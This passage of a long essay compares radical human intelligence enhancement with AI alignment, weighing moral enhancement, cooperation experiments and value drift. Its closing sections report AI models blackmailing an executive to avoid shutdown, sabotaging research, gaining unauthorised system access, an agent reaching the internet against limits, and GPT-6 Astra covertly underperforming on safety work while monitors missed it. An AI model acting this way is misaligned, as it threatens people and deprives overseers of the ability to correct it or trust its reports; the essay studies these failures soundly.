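With *a* at 5% and *s* at 1%, it is 83%. If enhancement doubled both rates, it would still be 83%, but the outcome would arrive sooner. Doubling *a* and tripling *s* would lower it to 77%, while tripling *a* and doubling *s* would raise it to 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument also requires extra intelligence to help protection more than it helps the danger.

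Benson-Tilsen gives three arguments for that premise. The first is that good outcomes are a small share of the possible ones, so achieving them takes more understanding. Healing a patient with a knife, for example, requires knowing where to cut and what to do next, while injuring one does not. The second is that people trying to build a powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, whereas those trying to make it safe may get only one attempt and so depend more on working things out in advance. The third is that enhancement, if widely available, would strengthen the majority who want dangerous research stopped as well as the few who carry it out.

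These reasons suggest that safety is harder to achieve than danger, which is not quite what he needs to show. A problem can be so hard that even much more able people fail to solve it, while they quickly solve an easier and more dangerous one. The reversal test cannot show whether alignment is that kind of problem, because the answer depends on alignment itself.

### Fast changes and large ones

Institutions explain better than evolution does why a change in intelligence in either direction might be harmful. Courts, elections, financial audits and arms treaties developed among people with roughly today's range of ability. If intelligence suddenly fell, people would be unable to run them, and if it suddenly rose, the people who enforce the rules could be unable to follow what the cleverest rule-breakers were doing. The present level could then be the best one in the short term because institutions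 have been built around it, even if a more intelligent society would be better once they had caught up.

The harm would depend on how fast average ability rises. Suppose it rises by *r* points a year, and each year institutions close a fraction *k* of the gap between the average ability they suit and the actual average. The gap will settle at about *r*/*k*. If institutions closed 5% of the gap each year, they would end up 20 points behind if ability rose by one point a year, and 4 points behind if it rose by a fifth of a point.

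Bostrom and Ord discuss transition costs, but most of their examples are mild. Schools might have to redesign their lessons, games might become too easy, and gifted children might find life with ordinary parents difficult. They point out that society would go through such problems once and enjoy the benefits permanently. This is a good argument for accepting mild problems, but it fails if the transition could destroy civilisation, since that loss would be permanent too.

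For dangers of that size, they reply instead that uncertainty about a change favours leaving things alone only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains, and that people find losses easier to imagine. A tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or medicine. More intelligent people might also prevent pandemics, or notice threats that nobody has yet understood. All this is reasonable, but it depends on comparing expected losses with expected gains. The reversal test can show that an objector is biased, but it cannot estimate the risk, which that comparison requires.

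Average IQ would rise slowly. Millidge's trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million enhanced births, out of roughly 130 million worldwide. If each of those children gained 45 points, the average newborn's IQ would rise by about 3.5. But the number of exceptionally able people would grow very fast. On the usual bell curve, about 11 million people now alive have IQs above 145, and about five million of the enhanced children born each year would join them. The number would double in little more than two years. Lawmakers and institutions would have about twenty years to prepare before the first of these children grew up. They would then have to cope with a much larger elite in a population that was otherwise nearly unchanged.

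The reversal test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote, because a wider range of intelligence levels is more likely to contain a peak. Suppose that society gets steadily worse on either side of some best average IQ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 points below today's to 100 points above. A 5-point rise and a 5-point fall would both be harmful only if the best level were within 2.5 points of today's, which has a 2.5% chance. For 100-point changes, the chance that both would be harmful is 50%.

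A change can also overshoot. If the best level of intelligence were 20 points above today's, a gain of 15 points would help, a gain of 40 would leave society no better off than now, and a gain of 100 would be very harmful. So someone can think that a little more intelligence would be good and still oppose radical enhancement without contradiction or bias.

Bostrom and Ord's best answer to this is to extend the story of the poisoned water into a long series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy that offsets it and later by a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than anyone today. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. Such a point is hard to name, but so is the hour at which a child becomes an adult, and a child and an adult are still different. The people in the story also have years to adjust after every gain, so the story supports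 a gradual rise over many generations much better than a leap made in a single generation.

### Equality between the enhanced and everyone else

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would pose the greatest threat to human welfare. Bostrom (2004) reports in *Transhumanism* that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism. In his own *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama asked what rights enhanced people would claim, and what rights they would have compared with those left behind. He also asked whether anyone could realistically choose not to follow once some people had moved ahead, and warned that people in the poorest countries would probably not get the technology.

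Fukuyama's concern about equality rests partly on the idea that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, which enhancement might remove. Macmillan's textbook page *Francis Fukuyama* also presents Bostrom's reply that beings without a human essence can have intrinsic value too, and that moral progress is largely learning to stop discriminating on irrelevant grounds. If he is right, enhanced and unenhanced people would deserve equal concern. His argument is harder to apply to Fukuyama's question about what enhanced people would claim, since powerful people have often known what others deserved and not given it to them.

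Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to unequal access. If only the wealthy could afford an enhancement, they ask, would the world be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage instead? Anyone who says no has to explain why the present ability of the wealthy is exactly right. They also ask whether, when only elites could go to school, it would have been better to teach nobody to read.

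But they admit that the argument has a limit. It works for people who are already privileged, because damaging them would make society more equal and enhancing them would make it less equal. For someone of average welfare, a change in either direction makes society less equal, so an objector who cares about equality has a good reason to oppose both.

Agar fears that if only some people were radically enhanced, posthumans could tyrannize humans. Bostrom had already answered a similar worry in his FAQ. He expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the unenhanced, and saw no reason why they would divide into two hostile camps. He observed that the tallest 90% of the population could join together today and enslave the shortest 10%, but do not because laws and institutions protect people of unequal strength.

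The comparison with height suits moderate enhancement, because tall people have no great advantage over short ones and people of every height serve in the police and the courts. Posthumans would differ from us far more. Bostrom himself compares the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have only the protection humans choose to give them. If only posthumans could understand the most powerful weapons and the laws that governed them, unenhanced people would depend on posthumans' goodwill in much the same way.

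### From free choices to collective safety

Max More comes closest to holding that free choices produce a good society. He argues that no group of experts can understand or control a society of people like themselves, and that people running many voluntary experiments at once will find improvements that a central planner would miss. He favours the rule of law and warns that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences, which he would address by continuing to experiment and correcting the mistakes.

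Societies can learn only from mistakes that people survive. Bostrom's FAQ contrasts existential risks, which leave nobody to learn, with dangers such as car crashes and reactor meltdowns, which societies have learned from. It also describes protection from extinction as a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so each person has too little reason to contribute, even when all of them want the protection.

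Enhancement could be catastrophic even if nearly everyone chose well. Suppose a million enhanced people could each destroy civilisation, and each had a one in a million chance of ever doing so. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Individually harmless choices can also add up to harm. Bostrom notes that uploads could multiply by copying themselves. Even if they spread into space at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow only with the cube of time, while an unregulated population can grow exponentially. Between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth year of such an expansion, the reachable volume would grow a thousandfold, while a population growing by 1% a year would multiply by nearly 10^39. Bostrom concludes that average income would fall to bare subsistence long before then unless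 people limited their numbers or someone else limited them.

Not all transhumanists believe that freedom leads to safety. Bostrom wrote that individual choice may need to be restricted where it substantially affects others, and his work on evolution describes how competition could eliminate the kinds of lives most worth living. He calls global security the one nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project, and suggests better surveillance and a stronger international rule of law to achieve it. These proposals are hard to reconcile with More's distrust of central control. More does permit coercion in self-protection, but if a single person could end civilisation, self-protection might justify surveillance of everyone.

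In his FAQ, Bostrom called it unduly optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster before people become posthuman below 20%. He also wanted the technology quickly, because about 150,000 people die every day without access to it. These two concerns conflict whenever going faster means taking more risk. If the technology would have saved everyone who dies, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths, or 0.7% of the people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Counting future generations would make even smaller reductions worth a delay, and Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome.

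The FAQ also considers someone who intends to create, or become, a being capable of taking over the planet. The creator would have to make sure that the being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies, and the builders of a superintelligent machine should have to show that launching it was safer than the alternatives. A person who planned to become that powerful would presumably owe everyone else the same assurance. On this view, the right to enhance oneself ends at about the point where an enhanced human would become a superintelligence.

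## Whether greater intelligence brings wisdom and cooperation

IQ tests measure only some of the abilities that make a powerful person safe, so a high IQ would not show that someone could be trusted with enough power to take over the planet.

IQ tests mainly measure problem-solving ability, such as finding patterns and following long chains of reasoning. Good judgement means knowing which problems are worth solving, how likely one is to be wrong, and when to stop. Concern for others is how much their welfare counts in a person's decisions. Coordination is partly an ability of groups, whose members need to reach agreements, keep them and notice when someone breaks them.

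A brilliant biologist with poor judgement could start a pandemic by accident, and a biologist with excellent judgement but no concern for others could start one on purpose. Even careful and kind researchers may do dangerous work if each of them expects someone else to do it anyway. So enhancement is much safer if judgement, concern for others and the ability to cooperate improve along with problem-solving than if problem-solving improves alone.

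Selecting embryos for IQ would raise other abilities only to the extent that they share genes with it. If two traits are equally heritable, selection that raises one by *x* standard deviations raises the other by about *r* × *x*, where *r* is the correlation between the genetic effects on the two traits. Nobody knows *r* for good judgement. If it were 0.2, a gain of 45 IQ points, or three standard deviations, would improve judgement by 0.6 standard deviations. The average person selected this way would be more intelligent than 99.9% of people but have better judgement than only about 73% of them.

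Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement, but he presents this imbalance as an argument against it in the second part of his essay on intelligence amplification and existential risk. He counts wisdom and empathy as parts of intelligence in principle, but says that traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase, so in practice people will mostly increase IQ. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would do little harm if the child also gained an adult's self-control but would be a disaster otherwise.

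An enhanced adult would have at least an ordinary adult's self-control, so the comparison exaggerates. But ordinary self-control may be enough only because ordinary people can do limited damage. Most people occasionally lose their temper or take a foolish risk, which would be unsafe if they could design a virus.

### The argument for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published the best-known argument of this kind in 2008 and later developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future*. They start from the claim that harming is easier than helping. A driver can kill several people in seconds, but few people ever have the chance to save several lives so quickly. One reason, which Benson-Tilsen also gives, is that there are many more ways to damage a body or a society than to improve it.

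Scientific progress makes this difference more dangerous. In the mid-twentieth century, only a few states could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons and other new technologies to give perhaps millions of people that power during this century. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science behind these technologies. A tiny malicious minority could then cause a catastrophe, even if everyone else became wiser.

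They conclude that moral enhancement is urgent. By this they mean using biology, as well as education, to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. If safe and effective methods are a long way off, they see that as a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement in the meantime.

Persson and Savulescu also worry about the well-meaning majority. People evolved in small groups and still care much more about family and neighbours than about distant strangers or future generations. Famine and global warming can therefore continue without anyone intending them.

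### Objections to moral enhancement

The philosopher John Harris replies that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it would delay moral enhancement, which depends on scientific progress. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that the science Persson and Savulescu fear may let us make people much more moral.

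This objection is strong against stopping cognitive enhancement altogether, but weaker against putting moral enhancement first. Governments could pay more neuroscientists to study aggression and empathy without raising anyone's IQ. Smarter scientists would presumably make faster progress, but the dangerous technologies might still be ready before moral enhancement is.

Harris also argues that better thinking can itself make people more moral. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs, which education and reasoning can correct. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) goes further, arguing that cognitive and moral enhancement are inseparable aims because flourishing as a thinker requires certain moral goods. That may be true of raising and teaching a child, but it is much less true of embryo selection, since a laboratory can rank embryos by predicted IQ without aiming at anything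 moral.

Harris also objects that people who could not choose to do wrong would lose a valuable kind of freedom. Persson and Savulescu answer that most moral enhancement would leave people as free as those who are already kind. They also imagine an extreme case, the "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a terrible crime. They think preventing such crimes could be worth the lost freedom. But such a machine would be a form of AI oversight, much like Yudkowsky's Sysop, and its builders would have to get its values right before switching it on.

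Milder methods have their own dangers. A government that could adjust its citizens' moral feelings might make them obedient and call it virtue. People with more empathy for their own group might treat outsiders worse. No drug, implant or genetic test is known to make people reliably more moral. Studies of personality genetics mostly rely on questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and the resulting genetic scores predict character much less well than the best scores predict IQ.

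Even effective moral enhancement might not reach the people who most need it. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* (Andersson, 2014) argues that the moral failings that make enhancement desirable would also prevent it from working. People who care too little about strangers to give up anything for them have little reason to take a drug that would make them care more. Persson and Savulescu recognised this problem in 2008 and suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory.

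How much partial use would help depends on how the risk is spread across people. In the earlier example of a million people who each had a one in a million chance of destroying civilisation, the total risk was about 63%. A treatment that cut everyone's chance by nine tenths would lower it to about 10%. Suppose instead that 100 of the million each have a 1% chance and the rest have none. The total risk is again about 63%. If those 100 refuse the treatment, giving it to everyone else doesn't lower the risk unless it makes the others better at stopping them.

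### How very able people behave now

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that roughly 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from advanced AI, even though the subject is now well known. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with the ability to recognise and act on what matters most for humanity.

The small number of very intelligent people who work on existential risk is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nobody of any ability does this work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people with IQs above 145 do it, along with 1,000 of the other eight billion people. That would be about one in 11,000 of the first group and one in eight million of everyone else. The very intelligent would then be more than 700 times as likely to work on existential risk, even though almost none of them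 would do so.

Even in that case, creating more highly intelligent people would be an inefficient way to get more people working on safety. At a rate of one in 11,000, five million additional people with IQs above 145 would include about 450 who work on safety. The rest would do other things, and some of them might build dangerous technology.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that strategic judgement, skill in philosophy and the ability to organise large groups require both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits achieve much more if they are also intelligent. Intelligence can partly make up for a lack of them, but only inefficiently and with the help of good ideas from other people. He therefore wants to find ways to measure wisdom and to give enhanced children an upbringing and a culture that encourage it. If he is right, the benefits of enhancement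 depend heavily on the society the children grow up in.

### Intelligence in repeated games

Researchers have tested much more directly whether intelligence helps people cooperate. Most of them use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12. Defecting therefore earns a player more points in a single round, whatever the other player does.

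Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. If your partner will punish any defection by defecting for the rest of the match, you gain 2 points by defecting now but lose 23 in each later round. On average there are three more rounds to come, so you would lose 69 points in them.

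The researchers gave students at the University of Warwick a test of abstract reasoning and invited them back two days later. Higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions without being told they had been separated. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they met new partners and gained experience, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90% among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. A total of 792 people took part across all versions of the experiment.

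The more intelligent students were not simply nicer. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one unusual session. Intelligence also made little difference to cooperation in games where cheating brought no immediate gain. The lower scorers' main weakness was defecting more often right after both players had cooperated, which gave up a profitable arrangement to gain 2 points.

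An earlier paper, *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008), found a similar pattern across 36 studies of repeated prisoner's dilemmas run with American college students between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, a university entrance test. According to an earlier version of the paper quoted on Econlib, an economics website, students at the best colleges cooperated about 15% more often than typical students. Colleges differ in many other ways, including how wealthy their students are, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that ability itself matters.

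The laboratory findings have held up. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) repeated one of the Warwick researchers' later experiments, using enough players to have a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Again, intelligence did not predict who cooperated in the first round. More intelligent players were more likely to cooperate on condition that their partner did, and they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. *Leadership under the shadow of the future* (2023) found a similar pattern in a game with leaders and followers. More intelligent leaders were less likely to take advantage of others' contributions, and in simulations based on the players' strategies, more intelligent groups contributed more.

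Making fewer mistakes could be very valuable to powerful people who must keep an agreement for a long time. If two partners each defect by mistake in one round out of a hundred, they have a 37% chance of getting through fifty rounds without a mistake. If each does so in one round out of a thousand, the chance is 90%. The difference matters most when either side would respond to a single mistake with permanent hostility.

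But intelligence isn't the only trait that prevents such mistakes. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) grouped 256 people by how consistent their choices were, meaning how closely they fitted a single stable set of preferences. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. In the prisoner's dilemma that followed, cooperation rose to nearly 80% in the most consistent quarter, compared with about 50% among the rest.

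Consistency and intelligence were only mildly correlated, and they seem to prevent different mistakes. More intelligent players are better at keeping track of what their strategy requires after each move, while more consistent players are better at carrying it out. Selecting embryos for IQ might therefore improve people's ability to keep track of a strategy much more than their ability to follow it. Consistency is also only a small part of good judgement, since a fanatic could make perfectly consistent choices.

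### Groups of unequal ability

At least at first, enhanced people would live among unenhanced people too. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups, using 214 players in Heidelberg. Mixed groups cooperated more overall and earned more on average. Less intelligent players learned to cooperate from the others and benefited from doing so. In the first half of a session, people in the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less often than people in mixed groups.

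The more intelligent players did worse in mixed groups than among themselves. They also became less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected. The researchers explain this with a model in which harsh strategies do better as mistakes become more common. An enhanced person who saw everyone else as unreliable might likewise have good reasons to stop making agreements with them.

The players in that experiment did not know each other's scores, but most people would probably know who was enhanced. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such knowledge on 430 people in Germany. Some saw their own test score and a narrow range containing their partner's.

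In the prisoner's dilemma, showing players the scores made them about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round of a match, and the drop was larger when the scores were far apart. Players who knew they had the higher score trusted their partners less. The lower-scoring partners changed their own behaviour less, so they more often cooperated with someone who defected and earned less.

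The researchers also used a game in which the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. Players with the higher score insisted on their preferred outcome more often, but they did not get it more often because disagreements became more common. When the researchers made the unfavourable outcome much worse, giving both players more reason to resist it, showing the scores no longer significantly disrupted agreement.

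These gaps in ability were small compared with the gap between an average person and someone with an IQ of 145, let alone a posthuman. If mistrust keeps growing with the gap, enhanced and unenhanced people could find it difficult to cooperate with each other, even if each group cooperated well among themselves. But the players knew almost nothing about their partners except a test score, whereas in ordinary life people can also rely on reputations, contracts and courts.

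### Generosity and bias outside the laboratory

Records of real behaviour provide some evidence that intelligence goes with concern for others. Elinder and Erixson compared the cognitive test results of 1.2 million Swedes with public records and found that people with higher scores were more likely to give to charity, vote and own environmentally friendly cars. The pattern remained when they compared twins, which rules out most differences in family background. More intelligent people also described themselves as more altruistic in a survey. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that education explained part of the link but income did not.

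This is evidence against the idea that intelligence is entirely separate from morality. But voting and giving to charity require little sacrifice and earn other people's approval, so they are weak evidence of how someone would use enormous power. Even if enhanced people were better on average, some would still be dangerous. If one person in 10,000 were willing to kill on a huge scale, and the rate among enhanced people were half as high, ten million enhanced births a year would still include 500 such people.

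More intelligent people avoid many reasoning errors, but intelligence seems to offer much less protection against "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues found that this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that being good with numbers might even make the problem worse. They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table described a skin cream, numerate people usually interpreted it correctly. When the same figures described the effects of a gun ban, they did so mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most. Attempts to replicate this greater disagreement among numerate people have had mixed results, but there is little sign that numeracy cures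 the bias.

People who develop a dangerous technology usually have money, reputation or years of work invested in it, which can bias their judgement of its safety. A more able developer can find more of its flaws, but can also find better reasons to dismiss them. People with opposing interests may correct this bias if they are able enough to follow the argument. That favours enhancing people from many different groups, so that enhanced people in each group can check the others' reasoning.

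### Single decisions with high stakes

The experiments cover a narrow range of ability. The Heidelberg players had IQs from about 76 to 127, so the cooperative "high" group was on the whole far less intelligent than strongly enhanced people would be. The stakes were also tiny. Each point was worth 0.4 euro cents, so a player who cheated a cooperative partner gained less than one cent.

A large enough reward for cheating can make it the rational choice. Someone who always cooperated with the vengeful partner described above could expect 192 points over a match. Someone who cheated in the first round would get the reward for cheating and then an expected 75 points from the later rounds. Cheating is therefore a mistake when the reward is 50, but it yields more points than cooperating when the reward is more than 117, and a more intelligent player would also notice this sooner.

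Cooperation also depends on expecting to meet again. In Spain, 162 undergraduates played ten prisoner's dilemmas with a new partner each time, so they could not punish anyone in a later round. Students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less in the first games, while those who had earlier given more money to a stranger cooperated more. When the students then played ten rounds with the same partner, those with higher reasoning scores cooperated more at first, but the difference disappeared with experience. Better reasoning seems to help people see what a situation rewards, which in a single encounter is often defection.

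The decisions that could end civilisation partly resemble each kind of game. A person who released a deadly virus would probably suffer too, so better foresight should prevent some disasters, especially accidents. Scientists and governments also deal with each other repeatedly, and more able people might keep agreements more reliably. But someone who could seize permanent control in one move would face no later rounds in which others could punish them. Intelligence would help that person see the opportunity and use it without mistakes, but whether they took it would depend on how much they cared about everyone else.

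## Whose values are easier to secure, an enhanced person's or an AI's

Supporters of enhancement usually expect enhanced people to care about others because they would still be human. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", since even the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Millidge, however, thinks an AI's values would be easier to secure, and that a world of enhanced people would face a harder alignment problem than a world of AIs.

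### Starting with a human brain

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an enhanced person would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as other people. Nobody would have to design sympathy or shame into such a person. An AI trained to sound human might have very different motives, and its makers would struggle to understand them.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the much broader claim that any superhuman mind would avoid the alignment problem entirely if it worked closely enough like a human brain. This would include an upload, a genetically enlarged brain or even a coarse software imitation. But ordinary human brains have produced tyrants and murderers. A familiar design makes a person's motives easier to predict without making them good. A coarse imitation could also end up with the distorted values that TsviBT fears from a partly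 successful upload.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim less than this. Their enhanced researchers would be one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. They also accept that a weaker alignment problem would remain, because members of any group have interests of their own, and these matter much more when the group is building a superintelligence. So they propose guarding against a power grab by choosing altruistic candidates, enhancing them slowly and designing the institution well.

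Those safeguards suit adults better than embryos, which have no record of how they have treated other people. Genetic enhancement also would not be slow for the person who received it, because the whole change happens before birth. Iterated selection could run through many rounds in a laboratory without anyone growing up with the intermediate genomes. Going slowly would mean raising each generation to adulthood before making the next change. At 15 IQ points and 25 years per generation, a gain of 45 points would take 75 years.

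The organisers could instead enhance many embryos at once, wait for the children to grow up, and admit only the most altruistic adults to the project. But the people they rejected would be just as intelligent and would live outside the institution and its rules.

### Value drift

Even someone who starts with good values may lose them through value drift, a gradual change in what a person, lineage or society cares about. An enhanced person might lose interest in people who could no longer follow their thinking, or find clever reasons to break a promise. Years of holding power might also change them, a weakness that Yudkowsky in 2001 attributed to human evolution and did not expect an AI to share.

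Genetic selection for IQ could shift values before birth, as it could judgement, because it would also change any trait that shares genes with IQ. If the genetic correlation between IQ and warmth towards strangers were −0.1, a gain of three standard deviations in IQ would lower warmth by 0.3 standard deviations, and the average enhanced person would be warmer than about 38% of people. With a gain of seven standard deviations, that figure would be 24%. The correlation could just as well be positive, and the Swedish records of voting and charity suggest that it may be.

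Drift across generations could go further. If the correlation between each generation's values and those of its parents is 0.9, and nothing pulls values back, the correlation with the original values after ten generations will be 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Unenhanced families would drift in the same way, but some kinds of enhancement could make the drift much faster. Ten generations take about 250 years, and an upload that thought a thousand times faster than a biological person would experience 250 years in three months.

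Millidge doubts that human values have been stable even without enhancement, since most past societies would consider ours a moral decline. We think of the change as progress, but an AI whose values had shifted would approve of its new values too. Millidge argues that if whatever our descendants come to value is right because they will have thought about it for longer, the same reasoning would justify whatever an AI came to value.

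The two cases differ in at least one way, because shared feelings that come partly from biology have limited how far human values could drift. People in the past disagreed with us about slavery, religion and obedience, but they loved their children, feared pain and enjoyed company, much as we do. Raising an average person's IQ to 145 would probably leave these limits in place, since people with that IQ already have the usual range of values. Changes large enough to alter the emotions themselves could remove the limits, and Millidge's comparison with AI would then be fair.

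### Learning values from language

Millidge thinks the values people most want an AI to have are mainly cultural. People are born with drives for self-preservation, power, pleasure and status. Societies teach them fairness and care for others, mostly through language, because cooperation benefits the group. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can learn the same ideals. Millidge points out that today's models already understand conventional morality well and can apply it to fairly new situations.

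If he is right, there would be little reason to prefer enhanced humans unless human values required a biological brain, or people had special access to those values that no AI could gain. Millidge rejects both ideas. He also considers people poor candidates for alignment, because clever people can scheme, stage coups and behave well only while someone is watching, and wealth and power tend to make them worse.

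But someone can know what is right and not do it. Some people who feel no sympathy understand moral rules well and use that understanding to manipulate others. Moral teaching works on most children partly because they already want approval and dislike seeing others in pain. An AI could describe good behaviour accurately and still have no motive to behave that way.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured the gap between moral knowledge and behaviour. In its tests, a model working for a fictional organisation can reach its goal, or avoid a shutdown, by doing something plainly wrong. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, according to the Brazilian news report *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (Exame, 2026). Models of that generation could easily explain why blackmail is wrong. The researchers had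 deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would attempt blackmail in everyday use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to close the gap in another older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

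A set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. This is surprising because the model only gave advice in training but had to act in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs.

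Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think its safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character, and under other names it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. An AI therefore learns from human writing about both human ideals and how a bad AI would behave. To counter this, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on new stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% of runs to 19%.

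These results support Millidge's claim that an AI can acquire values through language, since explanations and stories changed what the models did as well as what they could say. But blackmail in 19% of runs is still far too much. The most obvious correction, training on scenarios close to the tests, brought the blackmail rate of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

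AIs can also acquire motives that compete with their stated values. People get theirs from evolution, while a model may get them from training that rewards it for finishing tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but worse at staying within users' limits and at reporting accurately what it had done. An ambitious employee might have the same faults, but this model developed them without any human drive for status.

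### The tools for correcting a mind

Millidge thinks people would be much more likely to be able to correct bad values in an AI than in an enhanced person. An AI's makers know how it learns, what data it learned from and which behaviour they rewarded. They can read its written reasoning and analyse the numbers inside it, perhaps without the AI knowing. They can stop it, return it to an earlier version, or make several copies and train each one differently. If one version turns out well, they can use copies of it everywhere.

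Nobody can inspect, test and retrain a person the way developers can with an AI. Brain scans reveal only fragments of thought, and people know when they are in a scanner. They choose much of what they read and hear, and often learn the opposite of what a teacher intends. No one can return an adult to age twelve and try a different upbringing. An experiment to find which genes produce a trustworthy adult would take about twenty years and raise serious ethical objections. Enhanced people would also turn out differently from one another, even if they were clones raised in similar homes.

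Millidge concludes that if we can't align AIs with all these advantages, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. That would follow if both started equally far from good values, but better tools may not make up for an AI's worse starting point. Parents have much cruder tools than AI developers, yet most of them raise children who never try to kill anyone, because they don't have to create a conscience from nothing.

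A company can suspend its AI models while it investigates one of them, but no government could do the same with a generation of enhanced people. Being able to stop an AI has already been useful. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet when it should have stayed offline. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and about two and a half hours later the company stopped the training run. It then suspended training and testing of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

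However, developers can only correct failures they notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January and which staff did not discover until August. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Few institutions could examine people's past conduct so thoroughly, but Anthropic still went seven months without knowing about a failure it needed to correct.

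### A failure in safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a failure that tests Millidge's argument more closely, because the company had nearly all the tools he lists. Its researchers had noticed in August that the model GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some safety research without disclosing it. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes one researcher whose project made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model.

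OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work looked like capabilities research and about 10% when it looked like safety research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed essentially the same on both.

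OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the model's underperformance. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's finding that in most of the sessions researchers had complained about, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. When OpenAI excluded every test run with an open refusal or a stated decision to withhold help, the gap was still 4.7 percentage points. It shrank to 0.75 points only after the company also excluded every run in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

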